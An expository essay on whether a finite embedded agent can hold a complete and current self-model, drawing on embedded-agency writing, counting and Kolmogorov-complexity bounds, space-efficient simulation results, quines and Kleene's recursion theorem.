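# Can a finite agent hold a complete and current model of its own code and hardware?

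## What a complete and current self-model would be

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People, animals and robots are embedded agents, and so is any program that makes choices while running on a real computer. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice mostly treat the agent as standing outside its environment, receiving observations and sending out actions, with as much room as it needs to represent that environment. An embedded agent has a problem that an outside agent doesn't, because a full model of its world would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. How much of itself can a finite agent describe, and can the description stay true while the agent runs?

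Much of the recent discussion starts from an argument in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She can also reason about herself and improve herself. Demski and Garrabrant write that "[a]n agent can't fit inside its own head," because a model of Emmy's environment in every detail would have to include every detail of Emmy, and that would take a self-model as big as Emmy herself.

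The argument needs two premises that are not defended at that point. The first is that no shorter description of the agent would do. The second is that the agent needs room for something besides its self-model, since an agent that consisted only of its self-model could hold one exactly as big as itself.

One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Embedded World-Models*, the instalment of the survey that contains the argument, gave a reason to care if the model is too small. The reader cited the Conant–Ashby theorem, a result from cybernetics usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and concluded that an agent's actions will fall short of the best possible if its model does not match the world piece for piece. The theorem probably does not support this conclusion. In the gloss that the same reader quotes, the regulator's *behaviour* represents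 the system, and behaviour can track a system without any stored description of it, as when a float valve, which has no memory, keeps a cistern at the right level.

Later in the survey, Demski and Garrabrant concede that, depending on how one defines the terms, an agent smaller than the world may well contain the right world-model. It might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Similarly, a beginner at chess can know all the rules without knowing whether White can force a win, although the rules already determine the answer. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the text version of the same instalment, adds that knowing something without knowing its consequences is not what knowledge usually means for a Bayesian, someone who represents beliefs as probabilities and updates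 them on evidence. An ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of every belief.

An agent cannot contain a complete and current model of itself, but it might hold a correct model of a world that includes it. These claims are compatible only because "model" means something different in each.

### An example machine

Suppose an agent is a machine with a store, meaning its whole memory, of 1,024 bits. Of these, 256 hold its code, a fixed program of, say, sixteen 16-bit instructions. The other 768 hold its working state, which is everything in the store that changes as the machine runs: counters, unfinished sums, past inputs, the marker for the next instruction, and any notes the machine keeps about itself. The hardware is the physical device that holds the store and executes the code. The hardware itself is not in the store, though the store may contain facts about it.

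With the code fixed, 768 bits allow $2^{768}$ different working states, or about $1.6 \times 10^{231}$. The machine's reachable states, the ones it can get into, may be far fewer. If the program only counts from 0 to 999 and starts again, and only the count and the marker change, there are at most 16,000 reachable states, which is a thousand numbers times sixteen places in the program.

The machine's self-model is the part of the store from which the machine can read or compute facts about itself. The self-model takes up some of the 1,024 bits, so a full self-model would also have to cover itself. The code can be part of the self-model, provided that the machine can read it.

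### Three senses of "model"

A model can be a description that the agent holds now, meaning a pattern of bits that specifies the facts in question when read by some fixed rule. If the machine keeps a second copy of its sixteen instructions in its working state, it holds a description of its code in this sense.

A self-model can also be an ability to look things up. In a machine with 1,024 bits of memory, a short routine can take a ten-bit address and fetch the bit stored there. This gives the machine access to every bit it has, one at a time, without a second copy. Whether that access counts as a self-model is partly a matter of taste. Someone with a dictionary does not know every word in it, but can look any of them up.

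Programmers have a more ambitious form of the same idea, called lazy evaluation. A program can represent the endless list of whole numbers by a rule ("start at 0, keep adding 1") and compute an entry only when it is needed. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a short reply to Demski and Garrabrant, applies this to an agent's model of a world that contains the agent. The agent is a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each cell of the tape depends on the cell and the head one moment before, always by the same rule, so a finite set of equations covers the machine's whole unending history. The paper puts those equations on the machine's own starting tape. To make that tape include a description of itself, it uses the trick behind a quine, which *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, by Chandra, Liu and colleagues, defines as a deterministic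 program that prints itself. The machine never writes out its full history, but uses the equations to work out particular values when it needs them.

Finally, a model can be a prediction, which requires the agent to compute a later state or action of its own before it occurs. If the agent needs 500 steps to work out what it will do 100 steps from now, it will act before it has the answer, so the computation is not a prediction.

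An agent can have one of these without the others. A machine whose program always outputs 0 can predict its output perfectly with a single bit of memory recording that its next output will be 0, yet hold almost no description of itself. A machine can also store a flawless copy of its code and predict nothing, because it never runs or analyses the copy.

Demski and Garrabrant think that only an agent larger than its environment can straightforwardly hold an exact model of that environment in its head and think through the consequences of every course of action. The first task is description, and the second is prediction. They concede that a short enough description might fit in a smaller agent's head, but this wouldn't make prediction any easier.

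### Complete at what level?

A self-model is complete if it determines every fact about the agent at a stated level of description. Without a stated level, the definition is empty, because the number of facts about the same machine can range from a handful to more than anyone could list, depending on the level.

The example machine's code is sixteen instructions long, or 256 bits, and its whole store holds 1,024 bits. Its circuits are made of transistors and wires. A common design for fast memory uses six transistors per bit, which makes 6,144 for the store alone, not counting the parts that do the computing. Those circuits are in turn made of many billions of particles, each with a position and a motion. Two machines from different factories could match in all 1,024 bits and differ in almost every detail at the level of atoms. A model may therefore be complete at the level of bits and still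 omit what the chip is made of, how warm it is, and which of its cells is about to fail.

When Demski and Garrabrant speak of modelling the agent "in every detail", they seem to mean at the lowest level, where their claim is easiest to believe. They also point out that models at different levels do not match perfectly, that translating between them is a separate problem, and that they may contradict one another. In the example machine, a description in bits treats every memory cell as holding 0 or 1, but a worn cell whose voltage has drifted halfway holds neither, and may read as 0 one time and 1 the next. A description of the circuits can include that halfway voltage, which a description in bits has no way to represent.

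### Current as well as complete

A self-model is current if it is true of the agent at the moment the agent holds it. This is a further requirement, and how hard it is to meet depends on the part of the agent being described. The example machine's code never changes, so a correct description of it stays correct, but the working state changes constantly. Suppose that at step 100 the machine finishes writing a note that a certain counter stands at 57, and at step 101 the counter moves to 58. The note was correct at step 100 but is now false. Writing the note also altered the working state, since the note is part of it. Hardware also changes without being instructed to, as it heats up and wears out.

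Demski and Garrabrant describe a related problem as drawing a map of a territory that includes the map. In their example, someone wants to draw an accurate map of the final route of a road under construction, but no map can be right because the builders will see it and build the road to prove it wrong. The general point in MIRI's text is that "different maps create different worlds", wording that was added in a later revision, according to *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*.

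The mapmaker in the road example fails because the map is a prediction of the road's route, and the route depends on the map. A map of the stretch already built would not have this problem. The problem is separate from the argument about size, since it would arise even if the map were one pencil line on a very large sheet of paper. It also differs from the counter example, where a record goes out of date.

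### What one can ask of the machine

For the 1,024-bit machine, the general question breaks up into at least these:

- Can it hold a description of its code? That is 256 bits, and the code is already in the store once.
- Can it hold a description of its working state? That is 768 bits, some of which would have to contain the description.
- Can it hold its own circuit diagram? The answer depends on how regular the circuit is and how much the reader of the diagram already knows.
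- Can it know its physical condition, such as its temperature or the health of its memory cells? Nothing in the code settles this, so the machine would have to measure.
- Can it compute its next step before taking it? This needs the code, the working state and any incoming signal, and it needs them in time.

There is no reason to expect one answer to all five, and people who disagree about self-models are often thinking of different ones.

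In *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant hold that a fully detailed self-model would be too big to fit inside the agent. Lewandowski et al. start from a similar picture in *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is an automaton under permanent constraint, which they prove equivalent to an agent facing a world with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe. One reader of *Embedded World-Models* was not persuaded that the impossibility holds in general, and could not tell which assumptions it rests on.

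The author of *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* thinks the difficulty is in the wrong place. Writing down a model that contains itself is not hard, on this view. The trouble comes with the questions one puts to it, some of which take longer to answer than the agent has, and some of which have no answer. Program the machine to work out what its first output will be and then to output something else, and it may compute forever. In that case there is no first output, and an observer with unlimited computing power could not say what it was either. (The author's machine has an endless tape, so it never runs short of room. A store of 1,024 bits might.)

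Views on prediction are more sharply divided. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can predict all of its own future, however well informed it is. Yet the revised *Embedded Agency* relies partly on the idea that a sufficiently smart agent with access to its own source code can always deduce what it would do in each situation. Reflective oracles, which randomise wherever a definite answer would contradict itself, formally avoid some of the paradoxes but require unlimited processing power.

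Demski and Garrabrant report a common suggestion that an AI system may know its source code perfectly but cannot perfectly know the hardware it runs on. People suggest this to escape a puzzle about choice, and Demski and Garrabrant do not argue for it themselves. Knowledge of the code is not so easily separated from knowledge of the hardware, because the machine reads its code through its hardware, and a faulty memory cell could give it a wrong account of either.

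## How much of itself a finite store can describe

More than a century ago, in his essay *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the problem of size with a map. He imagined someone drawing a perfectly exact map of England on a levelled piece of English ground. The map has to show every marking on the surface of England, including the map itself. It must therefore contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. If any copy had no further copy inside it, the map would not be exact.

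Royce granted that nobody could build the perfect map, but he did not conclude that it is a contradiction. A single plan accounts for the whole series of copies, which close in on one point whose position could be worked out exactly. He relied on the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can all be paired, one to one, with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers meet this definition, because pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on uses every whole number on one side and only the even ones on the other. No finite collection can be paired this way. The map of England also pairs all the points of a whole, England, with the points in one part of it, so it can exist only if the ground has infinitely many points.

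Readers of Demski and Garrabrant had the same dispute. One objected to the line about an agent not fitting inside its own head, because many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that real computers have finite memory, while fractals can contain such copies only because they are infinite sets, in which a part can have as many elements as the whole. The reply seems right for any agent whose store has a fixed number of bits.

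In a finite picture, the nesting ends after a few copies. Suppose England is an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that contains a map of itself at one-tenth scale. The map measures 100 by 100 pixels, the copy inside it measures 10 by 10, and the third copy is a single pixel, too small to contain a fourth.

The map has a problem well before the third copy. Each of its pixels stands for a hundred pixels of England, and is accurate only if all hundred are the same colour. Suppose the map has no errors and exactly fills one square of a ten-by-ten grid laid over England. Then England consists of single-coloured blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. The map is part of England, so it consists of such blocks too. Since the map shows England at one-tenth scale, England must then consist of single-coloured blocks of 100 by 100. The map fills one of these larger blocks, so it has only one colour. It can therefore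 be free of errors only if all of England is that colour.

Part of the problem is that a picture uses as many pixels for a patch of empty sea as for an equal area of London. An agent's self-model can use any encoding, so the next step is to find a limit that holds for all of them.

### Counting the reachable states

Suppose $m$ bits of the store serve as the self-model, and a fixed rule turns them into a claim about the contents of the entire store. The model is complete at the level of bits, and current, only if the claim is correct in every reachable state. If two reachable states have the same $m$ bits, the rule produces the same claim for both, which is wrong for at least one. A complete and current model therefore requires that no two reachable states share the same $m$ bits. This condition is also sufficient, because the rule can then be a table that lists each pattern of $m$ bits next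 to the one state in which it occurs.

With $R$ for the set of reachable states, and $\pi(s)$ for the $m$ bits of the model in state $s$, the model is complete exactly when $\pi$ is one-to-one on $R$. There are only $2^m$ patterns of $m$ bits, so

$$|R| \le 2^m.$$

Everything outside the model is therefore a function of the model. If the other bits could differ while the model stayed the same, two reachable states would share one model pattern. The rest of the store can still be useful, but it can't hold any information that the model lacks.

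The counting program from the example machine shows how small a complete model can be. The count needs 10 bits, and the marker for the next instruction needs 4. Those 14 bits distinguish all 16,000 states, and the other 1,010 bits of the store never change. So this machine has a complete and current self-model in 14 bits, although one might hesitate to call them a model, since they are just the part of the machine that changes.

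At the other extreme, a machine that can reach all $2^{768}$ of its working states needs a model of 768 bits, which is as large as the whole working state. The claim that an agent can't fit inside its own head is therefore right for an agent that can reach every state its memory allows, but it weakens as the number of reachable states falls.

A machine with a mirrored store falls between these cases. Its 768 bits of working state are split into two halves of 384. The program uses one half freely, and the other half always equals it. The machine therefore has $2^{384}$ reachable states and a 384-bit model, which is exactly what the bound allows. The mirror is a complete self-model because both halves can be read from it. Royce's regress doesn't start, because the mirror contains no smaller mirror and needs none. The rule for reading it ("the other half is the same as this one") already covers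 the whole working state.

The price is half the working state. A machine with 384 bits of working state and no mirror could get into just as many states and do the same work. (The mirror must also change whenever the free half does, which raises problems of timing that belong with keeping a model up to date.)

The smaller a complete self-model is, the fewer working states it leaves the machine. If only 100 bits serve as the model, the machine can have at most $2^{100}$ working states, because its other 668 bits can only repeat or rearrange the information in those 100. A 700-bit model constrains only the 68 bits outside it. But most of that model is ordinary working memory that the machine reads directly, rather than a copy of anything. An agent therefore gives up the least capacity for a complete self-model by counting more and more of itself as the model.

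An incomplete model leaves more than one working state possible. If all $2^{768}$ working states are reachable and the model has 384 bits, each pattern in the model is compatible with $2^{384}$ states on average. For many purposes this may not matter. For example, a model can record whether the machine's task queue is full without recording every bit in the queue.

The counting argument doesn't count the space the agent needs to store the reading rule, which can be large. Written as a table with 16,000 rows of 1,024 bits, the rule for the counting program would take more than 16 million bits, or 16,000 times the size of the store it describes. The machine couldn't hold that table, though an outside engineer could. The counting program can use a short rule instead, because all but 14 of the bits don't change. Where no short rule exists, a model can be complete by the counting test and still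 be useless to the agent that holds it.

### How far compression goes

The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits and then stops is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, since a program of a few lines prints it. Lewandowski et al. use a slightly more general form, in which the program may also consult a second string $y$:

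$$K_U(x \mid y) = \min\{|c| : U(c, y) = x\}.$$

Here $U$ is the machine that runs the program $c$, and $|c|$ is the program's length in bits. Changing $U$ alters the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount. This hardly matters for strings of a billion bits, but it might for the example machine, because the fixed amount could easily exceed 1,024 bits.

Most strings have no short description, and the proof takes only a few lines. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one of them by more than $c$ bits, one needs a program of at most $n-c-1$ bits, and the number of programs that short, counting the empty one, is

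$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-c-1} = 2^{n-c} - 1.$$

There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^c$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ have such a program. Of all possible contents of the 768-bit working state, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. These limits hold for every method of compression.

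Files on real computers do compress, because they are far from random strings. People write programs, for example, by reusing a small stock of instructions and patterns, so a few sequences recur often and a short code can stand for each. A record of unpredictable input has no such pattern to exploit. If a machine stores the results of 500 fair coin tosses, all $2^{500}$ possible records are equally likely, and the chance that even the best compression program saves more than 10 bits is less than one in a thousand. Most input is less random than that. In a photograph, for instance, neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and compression can remove this redundancy, leaving the unpredictable part.

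An agent that compresses its memories and fills the freed space with new ones will end up with a working state that can hardly be compressed further. An agent has room for a short, complete model of itself only to the extent that it wastes memory, so a well-designed agent has little room for one.

Compression also has running costs. Suppose each 16-bit instruction of the example machine consists of a 6-bit operation and a 10-bit address, and that the program uses only eight different addresses. A table of the eight addresses takes 80 bits. Each instruction can then give a 3-bit position in the table in place of the full address, so the sixteen instructions take $16 \times 9 = 144$ bits. The total comes to 224 bits, a saving of 32. But the machine needs a routine to turn the short form back into the long one, and 32 bits is room for two instructions. The decompressor would almost certainly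 cost more than it saves. In a program of a million instructions the same decompressor would cost next to nothing by comparison, so this objection mainly affects small machines. (A machine that can read its own code where it stands has no need of a second copy, compressed or not.)

The decompressor also needs scratch space, meaning room for unfinished results. It can produce the description one bit at a time instead of unpacking it all at once, but it still has to keep track of its position, and a machine with a full store seems to have no room for that. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) describes a line of research that offers a way round this. The research is on machines that borrow memory full of arbitrary data, use it to help with a computation, and restore it perfectly at the end.

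A small piece of arithmetic shows how borrowing can work. Suppose two registers hold 5 and 7, which the machine must not lose, and it wants the product of 2 and 3. It can add these numbers into a register or take them out again, but has no room to write them down by themselves. It adds and removes them in turn, and at four moments it adds the product of the two registers to a running total, or subtracts it:

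$$(5+2)(7+3) - (5+2)\cdot 7 - 5\cdot(7+3) + 5\cdot 7 = 70 - 49 - 50 + 35 = 6.$$

The total has gone up by $2 \times 3$, and the registers hold 5 and 7 again. This works for any starting numbers. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) describes such intermediate results as masked by the contents of the borrowed memory.

Borrowing bits in this way gives a self-model only limited help. The borrowed bits change while the computation runs, so a description of their original contents is out of date until the machine restores them. The method can give the machine some information about its state before the borrowing and about the restored part of the store afterwards, but no description of itself during the computation.

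### Why no agent can be sure its description is the shortest

An agent with limited storage may want to know how short its self-description could be, but the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that no general method can certify this. Suppose a program certifies statements of the form "this string has no description shorter than $L$ bits" and never certifies a false one. A second program could run this certifier until it certifies such a statement with $L$ equal to one million, then print the string. If the certifier takes 10,000 bits, the second program might take 11,000, since it adds only the number one million and a few instructions. The second program would then be an 11,000-bit description of the string, which contradicts the certificate. The certifier therefore can't issue that certificate, and in general it can't certify that a string needs a description much longer than the certifier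 itself.

By the counting argument, almost every string of two million bits lacks a description shorter than a million bits, but the certifier can't prove this for any particular string. A program that always found the shortest description could serve as a certifier, so no such program exists either.

Checking that a given description works is far easier, since the agent can run it and compare the result. The agent can therefore keep improving its self-description, but in general it will never know whether it has finished.

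Chaitin's argument is about machines with unlimited memory. For a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, trying every program would in principle find the shortest description. Lewandowski et al. point out that this takes more resources than the automaton has. About $10^{77}$ programs are shorter than the example machine's 256 bits of code, and some of them never stop. Counting steps would identify these, because a program confined to 768 bits of working state must be repeating itself after $2^{768}$ steps, but a counter that goes that high needs more than 768 bits.

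This limit still allows an agent to hold a complete self-model, because a complete model need not be the shortest one. But if an agent's self-description doesn't fit in its store, the agent generally cannot prove that no shorter description would fit.

### Recomputing the present from the past

Some strings that look random have very short descriptions, and the state of a running machine may be one of them. A deterministic machine that receives no outside signals can go through only one sequence of states from a given starting state, so the starting state and the number of steps taken determine its present state. If the example machine began with a working state of all zeros and has run for a million steps, its 768 bits may look scrambled, but the code, the word "zeros" and a 20-bit step count determine them all. This agrees with the counting result, because in a million steps the machine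 visits at most 1,000,001 states, fewer than the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns of 20 bits.

The scheme fails when the machine takes input. A machine with a camera has to add everything the camera sent to the description, and once this includes 768 unpredictable bits, the log of input is as long as the working state it was supposed to replace.

Even without input, the machine has to carry out the recomputation. The obvious way is to run the program again from the start, which takes another 768 bits for the second run. If the machine's working state is already in full use, it doesn't have those bits. The rerun also takes time. If a machine spends a million steps reconstructing its state at step one million, it finishes at step two million or later, so the description is at least a million steps out of date.

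For fifty years, the best known general method for rerunning a computation of $t$ steps needed about $t/\log t$ memory cells, only slightly fewer than the $t$ cells the original run might have used. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ cells are enough. For a run of a trillion steps, that is about six million cells instead of up to a trillion, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. Williams writes that most researchers had believed for decades that a saving this large was impossible.

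The proof divides the run into blocks of $b$ steps and the memory into blocks of about $b$ cells. Each block of time depends on the contents of only a few memory blocks, each of which was last changed in some earlier block of time. Tracing these dependencies back from the final moment gives a tree with up to $t/b$ levels. The ordinary way to evaluate the tree stores a block of $b$ cells for every level, or up to $t$ cells in total, which saves no space. Williams instead used a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same space at every level by adding new values on top of old ones, much as in the example with 5 and 7. Each level then needs only a few extra bits, and the total space is smallest when $b$ is about $\sqrt{t \log t}$.

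The theorem gives some support to the idea that an agent could recompute the rest of itself on demand in a small part of its store, but it helps only a machine whose memory is large compared with the square root of its running time. A small machine that has been running for a long time gains nothing. For the example machine after a million steps, $\sqrt{t \log t}$ is about 4,500, while a plain rerun takes 768 bits and a counter.

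The theorem also concerns decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a given cell held a 1 at step $t$. The result therefore fits a self-model that the agent queries one bit at a time. It applies to multitape Turing machines, which have several tapes and move each head only one cell at a time. Ordinary computers can jump to any address, and Williams could not extend the proof to them, except where the addresses a program will use are easy to work out in advance.

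The worst difficulty is the running time of Williams's method, which Henzinger and colleagues give as $2^{O(\sqrt{t \log t})}$. For a computation of a million steps, again ignoring constants, the number of steps the method takes has more than a thousand digits, so an agent could never use it to learn anything about itself in time for the answer to matter.

Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announces extensions of the space bounds beyond multitape machines, in joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that has yet to appear. Henzinger and colleagues report that a manuscript from OpenAI gives a bound of roughly $T^{4/5}$ cells for a run of $T$ steps on machines that can jump to any address. For a trillion steps this would be about four billion cells, times a factor that grows slowly with $T$. Henzinger and colleagues themselves reduce the free space for multitape machines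 to about $\sqrt{T}$ by using borrowed memory. But for long runs the borrowed memory is far larger than anything the original run could have filled, so an agent could hardly provide it from its own store.

The same counting bound still applies. To recompute a state, the agent needs a starting point, a step count and a log of inputs, which together must distinguish all the reachable states.

### Capacity as a consequence of being embedded

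The "big world hypothesis" in machine learning is that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent with limited capacity does better to keep adapting than to settle on one fixed solution. Researchers usually study this by imposing a limit by hand, such as a cap on the agent's memory. Lewandowski et al. wanted a limit that follows from the agent being part of its world.

The agent's world is an infinite arrangement of cells that all change by the same local rule, and this rule can carry out any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite patch of cells, with some for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. A finite patch has finitely many states, so the agent has limited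 capacity in an unlimited world. The automaton also has a minimum size and may need several steps of the world for each step of its own, so in general it can't observe the world as finely or as often as the world changes.

Lewandowski et al. infer that the agent cannot produce some behaviours. After enough steps it has to return to an earlier state, so it can't generate a sequence whose repeating pattern is longer than its number of states. The argument assumes that the agent runs without outside input, since a long and varied input could lead even a simple automaton through a longer pattern.

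They then define a quantity called interactivity. It is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour taken by itself, minus the complexity of the same behaviour given the agent's past:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

An agent has high interactivity only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores close to zero because its future is easy to describe even without its past, and so does an agent that tosses coins, because its past doesn't help describe its future. Lewandowski et al. prove upper and lower bounds on the highest possible interactivity, and both bounds grow with the agent's capacity. For the lower bound, they construct an agent that uses part of its capacity to simulate a much smaller automaton and the rest to store its recent history. Their agent has to divide a fixed capacity between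 acting in complicated ways and predicting its own actions, just as the mirrored machine divides its bits between working and describing itself.

The upper bound looks less secure. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour, which includes its inputs, can't be more complex than the agent itself. But suppose a very simple agent repeatedly receives the same random million-digit number. The future is hard to describe from scratch but easy to describe given the past, so the interactivity is enormous even though the agent has almost no capacity. The bound appears to hold only for an agent that generates its own experience.

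The experiment in the same work uses such an agent, which observes only its own actions. The agent cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Lewandowski et al. instead compared the prediction errors of a predictor that kept learning with those of the same predictor frozen. They trained the agent's policy, which picks its actions, to make the difference as large as possible. Policies built from deep linear networks sustained the difference, and did better with more layers. Networks with the usual nonlinear units, which are normally more capable, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

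## Reading and referring to one's own code

Royce's perfect map can never be finished because it must include a picture of itself, which must include another picture, and so on. Writers on AI have applied the same reasoning to agents, whatever form their self-models take. If the reasoning is sound, no finite agent can describe itself completely, even if it has memory to spare.

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), a forum post based on ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, describes an imaginary agent called Cai that sees a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next one. Cai believes that it is a single black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Its computations are far too complicated for one tile, so this model must leave out most of Cai. Bensinger finds this unsurprising, because an agent that represented itself in full would have to represent itself representing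 itself, and so on "ad infinitum".

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, turn the argument into a theorem and sketch a proof. They define an agent as aware of something if it observes that thing and has a predictive model of it. They assume that the agent's computing resources are limited and that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them. If a process is aware of itself, its awareness is part of the process, so it must also be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. This would take more resources than a finite agent has, so they conclude that no process can be aware of itself.

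To extend this to whole agents, they draw an arrow from each process in the agent to every process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing at it, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has one, they treat a connected group of processes as a single larger process. This larger process can't be aware of itself either, so every agent has at least one internal process it is unaware of.

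Both versions assume that each level of self-representation is a new item that needs its own resources. That is true of Royce's map, but not of representations in general. "This sentence has five words" describes all of its own words, so no second sentence is needed to cover them. Similarly, if a process is aware of itself, its awareness is already among the things it is aware of. On the diagram, this is one arrow from a process back to itself, which the agent has to represent only once, however many times one follows it.

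Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether their diagrams can contain loops, but the second half of their proof is only about diagrams that do. A finite diagram in which every process has an arrow pointing at it must contain a loop, because tracing the arrows backwards eventually leads to a process already visited.

Their theorem may still be true, since awareness in their sense requires observation and prediction as well as a description. But they support it by claiming that a finite process would need infinitely many results to cover itself, which is false for descriptions, as a standard counterexample from programming shows.

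### Building a quine

A quine is a program that prints its own full source text without receiving that text as input. The obvious attempts to write one fail in a way that looks like the regress. *Self Aware Programs*, an online tutorial, starts with the program `Print "Print"`, which prints only the word "Print". Putting the whole program inside the quotation marks makes a longer program, which still prints only part of itself. No program of this form can work, because it always contains the text it prints plus a command and a pair of quotation marks.

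The way out is to use the same text twice. One begins with a template, which here is an instruction with nothing yet to act on:

`Print the text below, then print it again inside quotation marks.`

Next, one puts a quoted copy of the template underneath, as data for the instruction:

```
Print the text below, then print it again inside quotation marks.
"Print the text below, then print it again inside quotation marks."
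```

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the quoted text twice, first without its quotation marks and then with them. This produces the top line and then the bottom line, which together make up the whole program.

The quoted text gives the top line letter by letter. The rule gives the bottom line by putting quotation marks around the same text, so the program works without a smaller quotation inside the quotation.

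The same construction works in real programming languages. In Python, this is a complete quine:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The top line stores a template under the name `s`. `%r` marks a gap in the template, and the bottom line fills that gap with a quoted copy of the template. (`\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The program has 40 characters, counting the line break, and the quoted template makes up 21 of them.

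A longer program can include other instructions in the same way. Each instruction appears once for the machine to execute and once in the quotation, so a quine is roughly twice as long as the instructions it executes. Compressing the quotation can make the program shorter. If the executed instructions took up a million characters and their quotation compressed to half that length, the program would be about one and a half million characters long, plus the decompressor.

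### The recursion theorem

A program that only prints itself knows very little. In the forum discussion of Bensinger's post, one reader objected that simple quining merely copies a text verbatim, whereas an agent has to do something with its self-description. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s answers this. In the form given by Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, it covers every computation $A$ that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other input $w$. For any such $A$ there is a program $R$ that, for every $w$, does what $A$ would do if it received $R$'s own text:

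$$R(w) = A(R, w).$$

The $R$ inside the brackets stands for the text of the program. If $A$ counts the letters in the text it receives, $R$ counts its own letters. If $A$ returns the text unchanged, $R$ is a quine.

The proof in *Self Aware Programs* relies on an edit that a computer can easily make to a program. Suppose a program $p$ takes two inputs. Replacing the line that reads the first input with a line that sets it to $x$ produces a new program, $s(p, x)$, that takes only the second. If $p$ adds two numbers, for example, then $s(p, 5)$ adds 5 to whatever number it receives.

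Given any computation $A$, one writes a program $B$ that takes two inputs, $x$ and $w$. It treats $x$ as the text of a program, fixes that program's first input to be $x$ itself, and passes the result to $A$:

$$B(x, w) = A(s(x, x), w).$$

Now let $R$ be $s(B, B)$, the program $B$ with its own text fixed as its first input. Then

$$R(w) = B(B, w) = A(s(B, B), w) = A(R, w),$$

which is the theorem. The construction is a quine with more machinery. $B$ is the template, the text of $B$ is the quoted data, and $s(B, B)$ uses that text twice.

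Fenner points out that $R$ doesn't start with its description in memory. It computes the description at the start of its run, which takes time, and also takes memory if $R$ writes the description out in full. Converting $A$ into $R$ is mechanical, so one program can do it for every $A$.

Once $R$ has its own text, it can do anything with that text that a program can do with any text. One of Fenner's exercises is to write a program that reads a file and prints "That's me!" if the file matches the program's own source code. Another program calculates $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ by running its own text on the number 4 and multiplying the result by 5. An extension of the theorem provides two programs that each have the full text of both. Two agents can therefore hold each other's code as well as their own, even though each code refers to the other.

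Having access to its own code doesn't guarantee that a program can answer every question about that code. For example, a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the input it has just received will run forever without producing an answer.

Fenner thinks the theorem refutes the complaint that machines, unlike humans, are not self-aware. This seems too strong. People know almost nothing about whatever in the brain corresponds to their source code. They are aware of something closer to working state, such as a mood, an intention or a half-finished thought, and the theorem doesn't provide a description of that.

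Kleene's theorem lets us build a new program, $R$, that has a correct description of its own code. It also doesn't show that an existing program $A$ can find out its own code, so it doesn't help someone who has only $A$ and cannot rewrite it.

### Reading the code where it stands

A much simpler method works on a machine that keeps its program in readable memory. In GW-BASIC, an old programming language, the command `List` displays the program currently in memory. The one-line program `10 List` therefore prints itself, and so does any program that starts with that line. *Self Aware Programs* remarks that this looks like cheating. It is cheating if the puzzle is to write a program that prints its own text without reading it from memory, but an agent trying to learn its own code has no reason to avoid it.

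Reading its own code takes the example machine much less space than quoting it would. If its sixteen instructions had to include a quotation of themselves, the quoted text would take up about half of the 256 bits of code. That would leave about eight instructions for the machine's actual work and for the routine that rebuilds the full description. Writing out the description would take another 256 bits of working state.

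If the machine can read its own program memory, it needs only a ten-bit address and a few instructions to fetch each bit in turn.

The gap widens as the machine grows. A trillion-bit store needs 40-bit addresses, only four times as long as those of the example machine, but a quoted copy of the code grows in direct proportion to the code.

The recursion theorem is still useful for machines that can't read their own program. A textbook Turing machine, for example, keeps its rules in its control mechanism, and its head can read only the tape. Kleene's construction gives even this machine a description of itself. *Self Aware Programs* calls a subroutine built this way "pretty useless" in practice, and uses it only to prove theorems.

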